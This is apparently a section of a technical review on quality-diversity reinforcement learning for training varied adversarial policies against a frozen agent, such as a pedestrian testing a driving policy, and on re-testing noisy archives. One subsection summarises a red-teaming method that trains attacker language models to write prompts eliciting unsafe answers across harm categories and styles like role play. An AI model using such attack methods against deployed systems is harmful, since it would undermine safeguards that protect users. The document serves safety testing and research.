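The experiments used Brax, a physics simulator that runs on a GPU, and four robots: Ant, Half-Cheetah, Walker and Humanoid. Humanoid is the hardest, with 227 inputs and 17 joint torques. No task had an adversary. Each method ran with four seeds. The baselines were PGA-ME, QD-PG, a version of CMA-MEGA that uses the gradual archive rule and a TD3 critic for the objective, and a gradient-free variant of CMA-MAE for large networks.

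PPGA found the policy with the highest reward and had the highest QD score on all four robots. On Humanoid, its best policy scored more than four times as much as any baseline's. When Batra and colleagues re-ran every elite 50 times, PPGA still had the highest best reward on all four robots, but it kept its lead in QD score only on Humanoid and Ant.

Coverage was comparable to the baselines' except on Ant, where it was lower. Batra and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the action Gaussian, which PPO tends to shrink during training because steady actions get more reward. A policy with little randomness explores little, so its branches land near one another. They reset the spread to 1 in every round for Half-Cheetah and Walker but let it adapt on Ant and Humanoid. A tester who sees an adversary's branches land in only a few cells could first try resetting the spread.

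PPGA also reaches fewer remote cells than a method that uses mutation, because it moves only along gradients. Its coverage fell slightly on finer grids of 50 by 50 cells, and Batra and colleagues note that random mutation sometimes lands in a distant cell.

### What the ablations show

All the ablations used Humanoid. The first two removed the measures.

| | Best reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
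| PPGA | 9,677 | 98.67% |
| PPGA with the objective's gradient only | 9,653 | 32.06% |
| Ordinary PPO, storing intermediate policies in an archive | 9,651 | under 1% |

Searching for diversity hardly changed the best reward. The last coverage figure is approximate, because Batra and colleagues report a grid of 100 cells, on which a single elite would already give 1% coverage. The ordering is still clear, and it matters for adversaries because plain PPO is good at finding one strong policy, but saving its intermediate versions gives almost no variety.

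The third ablation replaced PPO with TD3 and failed to find good policies. Its coverage was 100%, but Batra and colleagues read this as a symptom of the failure, because the step size of xNES had exploded and the resulting erratic policies were landing in far-off cells by chance. They conclude that PPO suits this kind of search and TD3 does not. However, TD3 got far fewer policy updates than PPO. $N_1$ and $N_2$ were 10 for both, but for TD3 this meant ten training steps on one batch each. Since TD3 updated its policy every second step, it made about five policy updates, compared with 320 for a PPO copy. TD3's critics did carry over from round to round, but the result doesn't rule out that TD3 would work with more training per round.

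The fourth varied how long PPO trains:

- With 5 iterations for the gradients and 10 for the walk, PPGA did as well as with 10 and 10, and its results were the most consistent.
- With 10 for the gradients and 5 for the walk, coverage fell and results varied widely between runs.
- With 1 and 1, PPGA reached slightly more than half the performance of the default.

A rough direction for the branches therefore seems to be enough, because the ranking filters out the bad ones, while a short walk leaves the search stuck. A tester with little simulator time should cut $N_1$ before $N_2$. Even so, the branches alone take 3,000 episodes per round, before any PPO training. That is more than half the budget of the first run on the crossing.

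### Comparing PPGA with a repulsive population

RePPO trains a fixed population of policies with PPO and pushes similar ones apart, without the archive, branches or coefficient search. Hedayatian and colleagues compared it with PPGA on the same four robots with five seeds. PPGA ran for 200 rounds, or 2.74 billion environment steps, and RePPO ran for 2.05 billion steps. The table excludes policies that score below 10% of the best one on a task (25% on Ant).

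| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best objective, PPGA | 1,183 | 5,398 | 9,907 | 6,866 |
| Best objective, RePPO | 4,090 | 9,536 | 8,190 | 7,764 |
| Mean objective, PPGA | 752 | 2,659 | 6,298 | 2,608 |
| Mean objective, RePPO | 3,011 | 4,419 | 6,130 | 4,035 |
| Effective number of behaviours, PPGA | 1.16 | 3.17 | 2.99 | 4.26 |
| Effective number of behaviours, RePPO | 1.82 | 6.02 | 6.38 | 4.59 |
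| Quality and diversity combined, PPGA | 1,439 | 8,104 | 18,792 | 10,426 |
| Quality and diversity combined, RePPO | 5,492 | 26,571 | 39,089 | 18,511 |

PPGA found the best single policy on Humanoid and had a slightly higher mean there, but RePPO led on everything else. On Ant, an average of only two PPGA policies passed the filter. Without the filter, PPGA's Ant archive is far more diverse than RePPO's population, but Hedayatian and colleagues inspected archived policies and found many that stood nearly still with different legs in the air. An adversary's archive could fill up in the same way with pedestrians who stand at different spots on the pavement.

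In these results, PPGA's fourfold lead on Humanoid shrank to a factor of 2.0 over PGA-ME, which reached a best score of 4,961, and 1.3 over DCRL-ME, which reached 7,594. On Ant and Half-Cheetah, PPGA did not match ordinary PPO, though Batra and colleagues had reported that it did on every robot.

Part of the change may come from the set-up. Hedayatian and colleagues ported PPGA to a newer version of Brax with a different physics engine, and their archive learning rate for Half-Cheetah and Walker differs from the one Batra and colleagues report. PPGA also tests only 60,000 branches in 200 rounds, and its elites kept improving when Batra and colleagues doubled the length of their runs. The comparison shows that PPGA needs more simulation than RePPO to fill its much larger archive, but not how good that archive would eventually become.

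The same experiments included 32 independent PPO runs per robot that differed only in their random seeds. Their best policies matched or nearly matched the best in the experiments, but the effective number of behaviours was between 1.0 and 1.3. Training an adversary with 32 different seeds will therefore probably produce the same attack each time.

RePPO's main setting controls how strongly similar policies repel each other. On Humanoid, raising its limit from 0.1 to 1 increased the effective number of behaviours from 3.9 to 6.3 with almost no loss in the average objective. Raising it further to 8 added little diversity and cut the average by about a quarter. An intermediate population size also worked best. With the total number of steps fixed, 8 policies gave 3.8 distinct behaviours and 64 gave 7.0, but at 64 each policy received too little training and the average objective fell.

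A further experiment, in Lunar Lander, comes close to the crossing because its measures exist only at a single event. They are again the craft's position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground, so the signal is zero at every other step. RePPO's 32 policies had an effective number of 2.06 behaviours, compared with 1.05 for independent PPO runs. The CMA-MAE variant without gradients reached 2.05 with a lower average objective (135 against 185), on networks small enough to suit it well.

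An exact signal at the moment of impact may therefore be enough for an adversary, without a denser proxy. However, RePPO's landings differed mostly in position and hardly in speed. The objective rewards gentle landings, so a policy that varies its speed scores lower. At the crossing, every collision scores 10 regardless of speed, so the adversary would lose no reward by varying the impact speed. But the victim brakes, and the adversary receives the signal for a fast impact only after it has achieved one.

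## Training varied adversaries against a fixed agent

The walking robots in the PGA-ME, DCG-ME and PPGA experiments had no opponent, but an adversary shares its simulator with another agent, the victim. If both kept learning, each would face an environment that changed as the other improved. Keeping the victim's policy fixed avoids this problem.

### The victim becomes part of the simulator

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, start from a game with two players. In state $s$, the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_\nu$, and a transition function $T$ gives the next state. If the victim follows a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$, its action depends only on the state, so the game reduces to a problem with one player and a new transition function:

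$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Training an adversary against a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the agent's behavior is part of the environment. If the agent is a driver, for example, its braking is part of the simulator's physics, and any randomness in its choices is randomness in the environment. Training the adversary requires the agent's actions but not its weights. PGA-ME, DCG-ME and PPGA work with states, actions and rewards, so they apply unchanged. Assuming a fixed agent is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

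The reduction is exact only if the victim responds to the current state alone. In three of Gleave and colleagues' four games, the victims had recurrent networks, which carry a memory that the adversary cannot observe. Adversaries trained with PPO still beat most of the victims in one of those three games, so PPO seems to tolerate some violation of the assumption. There is no comparable evidence for TD3.

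### The crossing as an adversarial task

The objective is again 10 minus the closest distance between car and pedestrian, and the measures are the car's speed and the pedestrian's angle at impact or closest approach. Training then repeats this loop:

1. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian in the same starting positions every time. Otherwise a network could score well just because it drew an easy start.
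2. At each of the 200 steps, the pedestrian's network chooses an acceleration, the frozen driving policy chooses steering and braking from its own sensor readings, and the simulator advances by 0.05 seconds.
3. The pedestrian earns the distance by which it has just beaten its closest approach. The search stores the state, the pedestrian's action, the reward and the next state, but doesn't need the driver's action.
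4. After the last step, the search computes the objective and the two measures and offers the pedestrian's network to the archive.
5. The emitter proposes new networks.

The three algorithms differ in step 5 and in what they need from the earlier steps:

| | What it needs from the crossing |
|---|---|
| PGA-ME | the distance reward |
| DCG-ME | the distance reward, with the achieved speed and angle attached to every stored step |
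| PPGA | the distance reward, a step signal for speed and two for angle |

No published experiment appears to train adversaries with PGA-ME, DCG-ME or PPGA. The closest evidence comes mostly from work that uses either policy gradients without an archive or an archive of adversaries without gradients. One study of attacks on language models combines policy gradients with an archive, but the archive stores attacks instead of policies.

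### A single adversary trained with PPO

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps in matches against earlier versions of their opponents. They trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the victim's training. These percentages don't include the search for good PPO settings, in which they sampled 100 combinations. The only reward came at the end of the match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

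In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The adversarial blocker won 86% of matches, compared with 47% for a normally trained one. It never stood up, but lay in contorted positions that made the runner fall without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of matches against this adversary, although it did worse against normal blockers. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone did not confuse the runner.

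The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where a player loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but the adversary's win rates against the other two were 62% and 45%, below those of normal opponents. The attack was weaker still with four-legged robots, where only 15 of the numbers a victim observed came from the adversary's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. A pedestrian could manipulate even fewer numbers if the driving policy saw it only as a position and a speed, so the policy's failures would have to come from how the pedestrian moves. A driver that works from camera images might be easier to confuse.

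The approach also worked outside robotics. Samvelyan describes adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, the leading Go program, by luring it into serious blunders. Amateur players beat these adversaries easily. Beating one victim therefore doesn't show general skill, and each successful run exposes one weakness.

At the crossing, 20 million steps would be 100,000 episodes, 20 times the budget of the first run.

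### Repeating the training with new seeds

The simplest way to get several adversaries is to train PPO again with different random seeds. This needs no archive, measures or new code, and each run optimises for a strong attack. Repeated PPO is therefore a baseline that any quality-diversity method should beat, by finding more distinct failures in the same total number of steps. Hedayatian and colleagues found that repeated PPO runs on the walking tasks nearly always ended in the same behaviour.

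*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result on an adversarial task. It used a multi-agent version of PPO to train teams of two or three cars to cause accidents with a fixed driving policy. The three target types were accidents during a left lane change, accidents during a right lane change, and rear-end collisions, and an accident counted only if the fixed policy was at fault. The baseline used the same handcrafted reward in each of three runs of 10 million steps and typically found one or two types. The paper's own method used a different reward in each run, one per accident type, and found close to three.

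Their way of counting favours the second approach. The most common accident type in the first run counts as 1, and each later run adds the share of its accidents that belong to the most common type not yet counted. If the baseline's accidents were 60% left, 30% right and 10% rear-end in every run, its count would be 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, although every run found all three types. The success rates are clearer evidence. With one tested policy on a highway, the baseline caused the three types in 34%, 40% and 2% of episodes, compared with 100%, 95% and 61% for the targeted rewards. At a roundabout, both methods succeeded much less often, and the baseline sometimes did better.

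The targeted rewards take more work. For each accident type, a language model writes six candidate reward functions, the method trains an adversary with each, and a person picks the best after watching videos. A learned reward model then gives higher rewards to accidents of the intended type. In one setting, adding this model raised the success rate from 32% to 89%. The procedure would be impractical for an archive of 400 cells, but it suits a tester looking for three specific failures.

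In the pedestrian crossing example, it also matters whether the driver could have avoided the collision. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a regret-based objective for training adversaries. A second agent learns to do well in the place of the victim, here the driver, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's result minus the victim's. If the pedestrian throws himself under the wheels, both drivers hit him, so the reward is zero. The adversary's policy must also be a best response to some other policy, which rules out pure sabotage. Training the second driver requires extra simulator runs, and as it improves, the rewards stored in a replay buffer go out of date.

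Gleave and colleagues also incidentally showed how to find a second attack. They trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping it. The new adversary also beat the original runner. Alternating between retraining the victim and training a new adversary can thus produce distinct adversaries one after another, but each needs a full training run, and the tester has to be able to retrain the victim.

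### Evolving both sides

Some quality-diversity searches evolve the victim as well. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) describes GAME, an algorithm that alternates between two sides, red and blue. Each generation, one side searches for varied solutions against a fixed set of opponents from the other side, and some of its elites become the opponents for the next generation.

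Each opponent gets its own archive, because a solution's score and measures both depend on the opponent it faced. In a shared archive, a solution would have no fixed place. GAME measures behaviour by passing images or video of the match through CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers. These lists are too long for a grid, so the archive instead keeps a set number of reference points. When a new behaviour is far enough from all of them, it replaces one of the two points closest to each other.

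The choice of opponents determines what the next generation learns to beat. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, compared four ways to choose 50 opponents from 1,000 elites:

- *Behaviour*, the original rule, groups the elites by how their matches looked and takes the best from each group.
- *Random* picks elites at random.
- *Ranking* plays every elite against the 50 previous opponents and records which of them it found easiest and hardest. It groups elites with similar rankings and takes the best from each group.
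- *Pareto* uses the same matches but treats the result against each opponent as a separate objective. It picks elites that no other elite beats on all of them.

They tested the rules on Pong and two pursuit games. In Cat-and-mouse, the cat is faster but turns slowly. In Pursuers-and-evaders, two pursuers chase two evaders of equal speed around an obstacle. The networks had fewer than a thousand weights. The search changed 30% of an elite's weights with Gaussian noise and used no gradient. Each run had 1.5 million matches, and the two rules that needed no extra matches got a larger search budget to compensate.

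The table shows the share of opponents beaten by the best solution from each run, as a median over 20 runs. The opponents came from all four variants.

| | Ranking | Pareto | Behaviour | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Mouse | 87.4% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Pursuers | 48.0% | 45.2% | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| Evaders | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Pong, left | 59.8% | 59.9% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
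| Pong, right | 64.1% | 61.7% | 57.5% | 58.3% |

The original rule did no better than chance overall, so how a single match looks is a poor guide to how a solution will challenge other opponents. Anne and colleagues recommend Ranking, although Pareto was level or slightly ahead in two rows. Ranking's clearest advantage was in producing at least one good solution against every opponent. Against the mouse that its cats found hardest to catch, its best cat scored 0.81, a catch after about 1.9 of the 5 seconds. Pareto's best cat scored 0.60, and the other two rules fell just short of 0.5, so under each of those two, at least one mouse escaped every cat.

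Ranking's set was not always the most varied. On the left side of Pong, it covered 40% of the groups of distinct challenges, while Behaviour covered 54%. In all three games, three or fewer well-chosen opponents could typically beat every solution in a set, so there were few distinct strategies to find.

Within one generation, GAME solves 50 fixed-victim problems at once, so a policy gradient could replace the mutations. A shared critic would then need the opponent's identity as an input. Testing a finished agent only requires evolving the adversaries. In the 2025 study, evolving both sides produced stronger solutions than a one-sided search on two tasks but covered less of the archive.

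Repeated runs of the same searcher gave no more coverage than one longer search in *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), which evolved small programs that fight each other, using language models instead of a gradient to propose changes. Four copies of the same model together filled 59% of the archive, and one longer search filled 63%. Four different models filled 81% with the same total number of model calls. Because the opponents changed during the search, Donaghy and Rastogi judged the final programs against a fixed set of opponents written by people.

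### An archive of attacks on language models

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient training with an archive to attack a fixed language model. The attackers are smaller language models that write prompts meant to draw harmful answers from it. The objective is the probability, as estimated by a judge model, that the answer is unsafe. The measures are 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack, such as role play or slang, which give the archive 154 cells. The cells hold prompts, and the search trains only four attackers.

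Each attacker receives a category $c$ and a style $s$ as instructions and writes a prompt $x$. The victim answers with $y$, and the reward is the average over answers of

$$p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)$$

The first two factors are the judges' probabilities that the attack has the requested category and style, and $r$ is the unsafe score. If the three factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36. DCG-ME also multiplies the reward by how closely the result matches a target, but it measures closeness by distance. Categories have no distances between them, so this reward uses the judges' probabilities instead.

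The archive also serves as the replay buffer. Each cell keeps several prompts and, when full, discards the one with the lowest unsafe score, so the training data stays varied. Every 400 training steps, the search reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the ones it already produces most.

The framework accepts any reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues used GFlowNets, which train a generator to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on the best one. They compared this combination with GFlowNets alone and with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. The table shows QD scores and coverage over five runs.

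| Victim | REINFORCE | GFlowNets | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2, 58% | 80.2, 74% | 102.2, 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.9, 58% | 77.0, 75% | 93.9, 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2, 68% | 101.3, 80% | 130.2, 98% |

All three methods started from the same attacker, which already covered 60%, 69% and 73% of the cells for the three victims. REINFORCE reduced that coverage against all three. This is direct evidence from an adversarial task that a plain policy gradient narrows the range of attacks while making them stronger. The archive and the conditional reward improved results almost entirely by filling more cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score per filled cell was about 0.69 with them and 0.70 with GFlowNets alone.

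The new method also beat Rainbow Teaming, which keeps an archive of prompts but improves them by mutation. Rainbow Teaming scored 32.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, with 40% coverage. The comparison is uneven because Rainbow Teaming started from the original prompts, while the trained attackers started from prompts that another attack method had already improved.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on smaller victims. Training several attackers was enough to beat both baselines. Using the archive as the buffer raised the score further, and the conditional reward raised it again. Reassigning the styles during training gave the best result. When a different judge model relabelled the styles, the ordering in the table stayed the same, though the scores fell by 2% to 14%.

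These attackers write a single prompt and control its style almost completely, while an adversary at the crossing acts 200 times and shares control of the outcome with the driver.

### When the victim controls the measures

A competent driver brakes, so the impact speed depends at least as much on the driver as on the pedestrian. Suppose the driver always slows to 3 metres per second or less before a collision. If the archive accepts only collisions, 17 of its 20 speed intervals, or 340 of its 400 cells, then stay empty whatever the pedestrian does.

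This affects PGA-ME little, because its critic ignores the measures. DCG-ME's gradient steps target behaviours that elites have already achieved, so they are also fairly safe. But its extension DCRL-ME also creates 64 candidates per round for targets drawn from the whole measure space, and about 54 of those targets would have impossible speeds. PPGA uses a quarter of its gradient training to raise the speed signal, which may only make the pedestrian approach faster.

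A good measure is one that the pedestrian can change and that also describes the failure, such as how long he was in view before the impact, which he can shorten by waiting behind the van. Measuring something he controls directly, such as his own speed, would be an easier fix, but the archive could then fill with 20 versions of the same driving error. Time in view also helps with blame, because a driver who had the pedestrian in view for four seconds has less excuse than one who had him in view for half a second.

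### When failures are rare

Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for winning, and PPO still learned in games that a random adversary won less than 1% of the time. But if a driver hits only one random pedestrian in 100,000, 20 million steps would include about one collision, so training needs a graded objective such as the distance reward.

A rare success can also get lost among the ordinary data a critic trains on. PGA-ME samples its training data uniformly from the buffer, as Faldor, Flageat and colleagues describe it. In each round, the critic trains on 76,800 transitions from a full buffer of one million, so it would train on a single collision step about once every 13 rounds.

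Sorting the buffer by archive cell, as in the red-teaming study, would help. Suppose 50 cells hold data, and the critic samples a cell at random, then a step from that cell. If the collision episode is alone in its cell, the critic draws the collision step once in 10,000 samples instead of once in a million. But if chance played a part in the collision, the critic will overestimate how often such luck occurs. Nobody has tested this kind of buffer with PGA-ME on an adversary.

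### When the victim changes

Developers may want to repair the victim while the search is running, but the stored transitions then no longer match the victim's behaviour. For example, if the old driver braked late when the pedestrian stepped out, the critic still assigns a high value to stepping out after the new driver has learned to brake early.

Old data leaves PGA-ME's buffer slowly. At the crossing, each round of 100 episodes replaces 2% of a full buffer, so after ten rounds 80% of the data would still describe the old driver. A tester should therefore empty the buffer after every repair.

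PPGA avoids this problem by collecting new data for each gradient, but its archive becomes outdated, as any archive does, because each elite's score and cell came from matches with the old victim. The thresholds also rise during the search, so if a cell's threshold has reached 8 and no adversary can score above 6 against the repaired driver, no new branch in that cell can count as an improvement. The tester has to reset the thresholds and rerun every elite, which takes at least 400 episodes for a full archive.

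GAME keeps the opponents fixed for a whole generation to avoid mixing old and new ones. In the 2025 study's battle game, each new generation started by replaying 100 solutions from that side's previous generation against 100 new opponents. This took 10,000 matches, compared with 100,000 for the search that followed. When Anne and colleagues left out the replays, the search kept producing novel solutions, but the best ones were significantly weaker.

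## Re-testing what the archive holds

When the victim changes, an archive's scores become out of date. In a simulator with random outcomes, the scores are unreliable even if the victim never changes, and they are usually too high.

### How luck gets into the archive

Many of the searches described so far run each candidate for a single episode. If the car's sensors are noisy, the same pedestrian may miss the car by two metres in one episode and by four in the next. Each cell keeps its highest score so far, which may come from a lucky episode rather than a good adversary.

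Suppose every adversary that lands in a certain cell has a true average score of 5, and chance moves the score of an episode by about 1 point (a standard deviation of 1). The elite's recorded score then depends on how many candidates the search has tried there:

| Candidates tested in the cell | Expected recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 5 |

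The first run on the crossing tests about 12 candidates per cell. If all 400 cells were full, its measured QD score would be about 2,650, while the true value would be 2,000. The walking experiments, with a million episodes for about a thousand cells, are closer to the last row.

Lucky scores in the archive can also keep out solutions that are truly better. After 100 candidates, a new adversary with a true score of 6 has only a 7% chance of beating the recorded 7.5. After 1,000, its chance is about 1%. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) explains that only ever luckier solutions can replace a lucky one, so the recorded scores drift further from the true ones.

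The effect is just as strong with a yes/no objective. If 12 candidates fall in the same cell and each causes a collision in 5% of episodes, running each one once gives a 46% chance that the cell records a collision.

The measures are noisy too. If an adversary's average behaviour lies in the middle of a crossing cell (1 metre per second by 18 degrees), with standard deviations of 0.5 metres per second and 9 degrees, it lands in that cell in only 47% of episodes. Near-identical copies of it can fill the neighbouring cells, which raises coverage without adding new behaviour.

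### Building a corrected archive

The remedy is to define the goal in terms of averages. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) states it as

$$\max_{\mathcal A}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\mathbb E[f_i]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E[m_i]\in\text{cell}_i$$

Each elite $i$ counts with its expected objective, and its expected measures must lie in the cell that holds it. A tester can estimate both after the search by building a *corrected archive*:

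1. Run every elite many times, with new random seeds. Batra and colleagues used 50 runs for PPGA.
2. Average the objective and each measure over those runs.
3. Insert the elites into an empty archive according to these averages, under the usual rule.
4. Recompute the QD score and coverage, with the same minimum objective as before.

*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the uncorrected version an illusory archive. In the following invented example, four elites share the same interval of impact angle and differ in speed:

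| Elite | Recorded score | Recorded speed | Average score | Average speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 8.6 | loses its cell to B |
| B | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | moves into A's cell |
| C | 7.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 3.4 | stays |
| D | 10.0 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 12.8 | moves to an empty cell |

The recorded QD score is 35.5 over four cells, and the corrected score is 19.5 over three. The *loss* is the difference divided by the recorded value, here 45% for the QD score and 25% for coverage.

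An average over episodes can misrepresent an elite's behaviour. If a car hits the pedestrian at 3 metres per second in half the episodes and passes him at 14 in the rest, its average speed is 8.5, which occurs in no episode. The tester should therefore also record how often each elite lands in its assigned cell. Angles need a circular average.

For the crossing, re-running each of up to 400 elites 50 times takes up to 20,000 episodes, four times as many as the first run. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves such re-runs out of each algorithm's budget, which is reasonable when comparing algorithms, but a tester has to include them in the budget.

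After re-testing, the archive can still only contain solutions that the search kept. If an elite with a lucky score displaced a better adversary partway through the search, re-testing the final archive will not recover that adversary.

### What re-testing found on walking robots

Re-testing can change which method looks best. PPGA, for example, kept its lead in QD score on only two of four robots, even though each branch's recorded score was already an average over ten episodes.

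Tjanaka and colleagues ran each elite for ten new episodes and compared the average objective with the recorded one. The table gives the mean difference per elite.

| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | −109 | −339 | −509 | −186 |
| CMA-MEGA, all gradients by perturbation | −52 | −106 | −187 | −86 |
| CMA-MEGA, critic for the objective | −49 | −81 | −274 | −97 |
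| PGA-ME | −4 | −92 | −435 | −74 |
| ME-ES | +78 | −645 | −631 | +2 |

Both CMA-MEGA variants lost significantly less score than MAP-Elites when re-tested on every robot. The best MAP-Elites policy on Hopper had a recorded score of 2,648, above the benchmark's threshold for learning to walk, but in a replay it hopped a few steps and fell over.

Part of the gap on Hopper arises because the perturbation variant started with lower scores. As a share of the average elite's shifted score, MAP-Elites lost about 28% and the perturbation variant about 18%. MAP-Elites also submitted twice as many candidates to the archive, but by the calculation above, going from 500 to 1,000 per cell raises the expected luck only from 3.0 to 3.2 standard deviations. Most of the remaining difference is probably because mutation produces gaits that work less consistently. These figures cover only the objective, so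 they don't show how many elites were in the wrong cell.

In their 2022 study of PGA-ME under uncertainty, Flageat and colleagues built full corrected archives for the same four robots, with 50 re-runs per elite and 20 searches per method. The only randomness was in the robot's starting joint positions, but it mattered because episodes end before the gait settles and an awkward start can make the robot fall.

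PGA-ME had the highest corrected QD score on all four robots. Its best policy lost less than 5% of its recorded score on Half-Cheetah and Ant, less than 10% on Walker and less than 20% on Hopper. The best MAP-Elites policy lost significantly more on every robot. Across the whole archive, MAP-Elites also lost more than PGA-ME, except on Hopper.

PGA-ME's archive lost less than that of MAP-Elites when its solutions were re-tested, although both algorithms insert solutions in the same way, after one episode. Flageat and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, because TD3 adds noise to the actions in its targets, which favours behaviour that survives small errors. Their ablation fits this explanation, since the version with mutation alone lost the most. But the critic does not use the measures, and on Half-Cheetah and Ant PGA-ME lost slightly more coverage than QD score.

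Flageat and colleagues also repeated the comparison with fixed starting positions, and PGA-ME still had the highest QD score on every robot, so its advantage does not depend on noise. On Ant, all the baselines scored lower with fixed starts. They suggest that random starts help exploration, but the scores in that comparison were uncorrected, so luck may have inflated those from random starts.

The two studies disagree about ME-ES. It had the lowest loss in QD score in the 2022 study of PGA-ME, but Tjanaka and colleagues found that its elites lost more than 600 points on two robots, so an estimated gradient does not by itself guarantee reliable elites. The results probably differ because the PGA-ME study ran each ME-ES candidate 30 times before insertion, while Tjanaka and colleagues ran each solution once.

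None of these experiments included a victim. An adversary's luck depends partly on what the victim happens to do, and it is untested whether a critic also steers adversaries towards repeatable attacks.

### Re-testing during the search

Some methods re-run solutions as the search goes along, so that a lucky elite can lose its place:

- *MAP-Elites-sampling* runs every candidate a fixed number of times, ten in the 2022 study. At the crossing, 5,000 episodes would then test only 500 candidates, little more than one per cell.
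- *Adaptive sampling* re-runs an elite each time a challenger fails to beat it, so the scores of long-standing elites become the most reliable. It keeps several solutions per cell, and one of them takes over if the elite turns out to belong elsewhere.
- *Archive-Sampling* re-runs the whole archive in every round. With a full crossing archive, that is at least 400 episodes on top of each round's new candidates.
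- *Deep-Grid* stores many solutions in each cell and treats them as repeated samples of one solution, which needs no extra episodes. On the walking robots its losses were close to those of plain MAP-Elites, probably because networks with similar measures can perform very differently.

Adaptive sampling suits the crossing best because it adds at most about one episode per rejected candidate. Flageat and colleagues note that adaptive sampling still converges much more slowly than plain MAP-Elites. With PGA-ME, the re-runs would also supply transitions to train the critic.

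### Signs that an estimated gradient has failed

A poor archive may come from a hard problem or from a gradient that points nowhere useful. Four signs help to tell them apart.

It is normal for gradient candidates to stop entering the archive late in a PGA-ME run, but in the early rounds it is a warning sign. A tester can check the gradient directly by moving an elite one step along it and one step against it, then running each version for 20 episodes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a true difference of more than about 0.6 between the two averages should usually show up. If there is no difference, the gradient is useless or the step is too small.

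A tester can check a perturbation estimate on a scenario without running more simulations by splitting the 50 mirrored pairs into two halves, computing a gradient from each and comparing their directions. In the linear case, the cosine between the two gradients should be about 0.66 with 12 parameters. For an adversary with 20,994 weights, it would be about 0.001, too small to distinguish from the chance variation of about 0.007, so an adversary needs the step test.

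An archive can have nearly complete coverage but poor scores. PPGA failed in this way when TD3 replaced PPO and the step size exploded. The tester should log the step size and the average objective per filled cell. A step size that keeps growing while the average stays flat suggests this failure, and a large loss of coverage after re-testing would be further evidence.

**The critic overestimates the return.** TD3's two critics limit overestimation but do not rule it out. The re-runs are enough to check for it, by comparing the critic's prediction for the first state and action with the average discounted return, so no extra runs are needed. At the crossing, any prediction above the initial distance must be wrong, because the rewards cannot add up to more than that.

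The greedy actor is the fairest policy for this test because the critic's targets assume that it chooses the future actions. A weak elite's return should therefore fall somewhat short of the prediction. A constant overestimate is also harmless, since only the critic's slope enters the gradient. It is better to test whether ten critic steps raise the measured return by roughly as much as the critic predicts.

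Gradient candidates from different parents land in the same cell. In a full archive of 400 cells, 49 randomly chosen parents occupy about 46 different cells. If their 49 gradient candidates land in fewer than ten, the critic is moving them toward the same few cells.

### Checking that a failure is real

An average score is not enough for a failure search. An adversary that hits the car in 1 of 50 re-runs would get a poor average and might lose its cell in the archive, but the failure may still matter. The humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a situation that makes it fall 2% of the time would raise that rate 2,200-fold. The tester should keep such cases and report how often each failure repeats.

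The collision count must leave out the episode that put the elite in the archive, because the search selected that episode for being a failure. At 95% confidence, if all 50 re-runs end in a collision, the true collision rate is above about 93%. If 10 do, the rate is between 10% and 34%, and if none do, it could still be as high as 7%.

The next check is whether the victim could have avoided the failure. A reference driver can show this, as in the regret objective. If the victim collides in all 50 episodes against an adversary and the reference in only 5 of 50, the failure was avoidable. If both collide nearly every time, a physical calculation can sometimes settle whether any driver could have done better. A car at 14 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, so if the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, no driver can stop in time, though one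 might still swerve.

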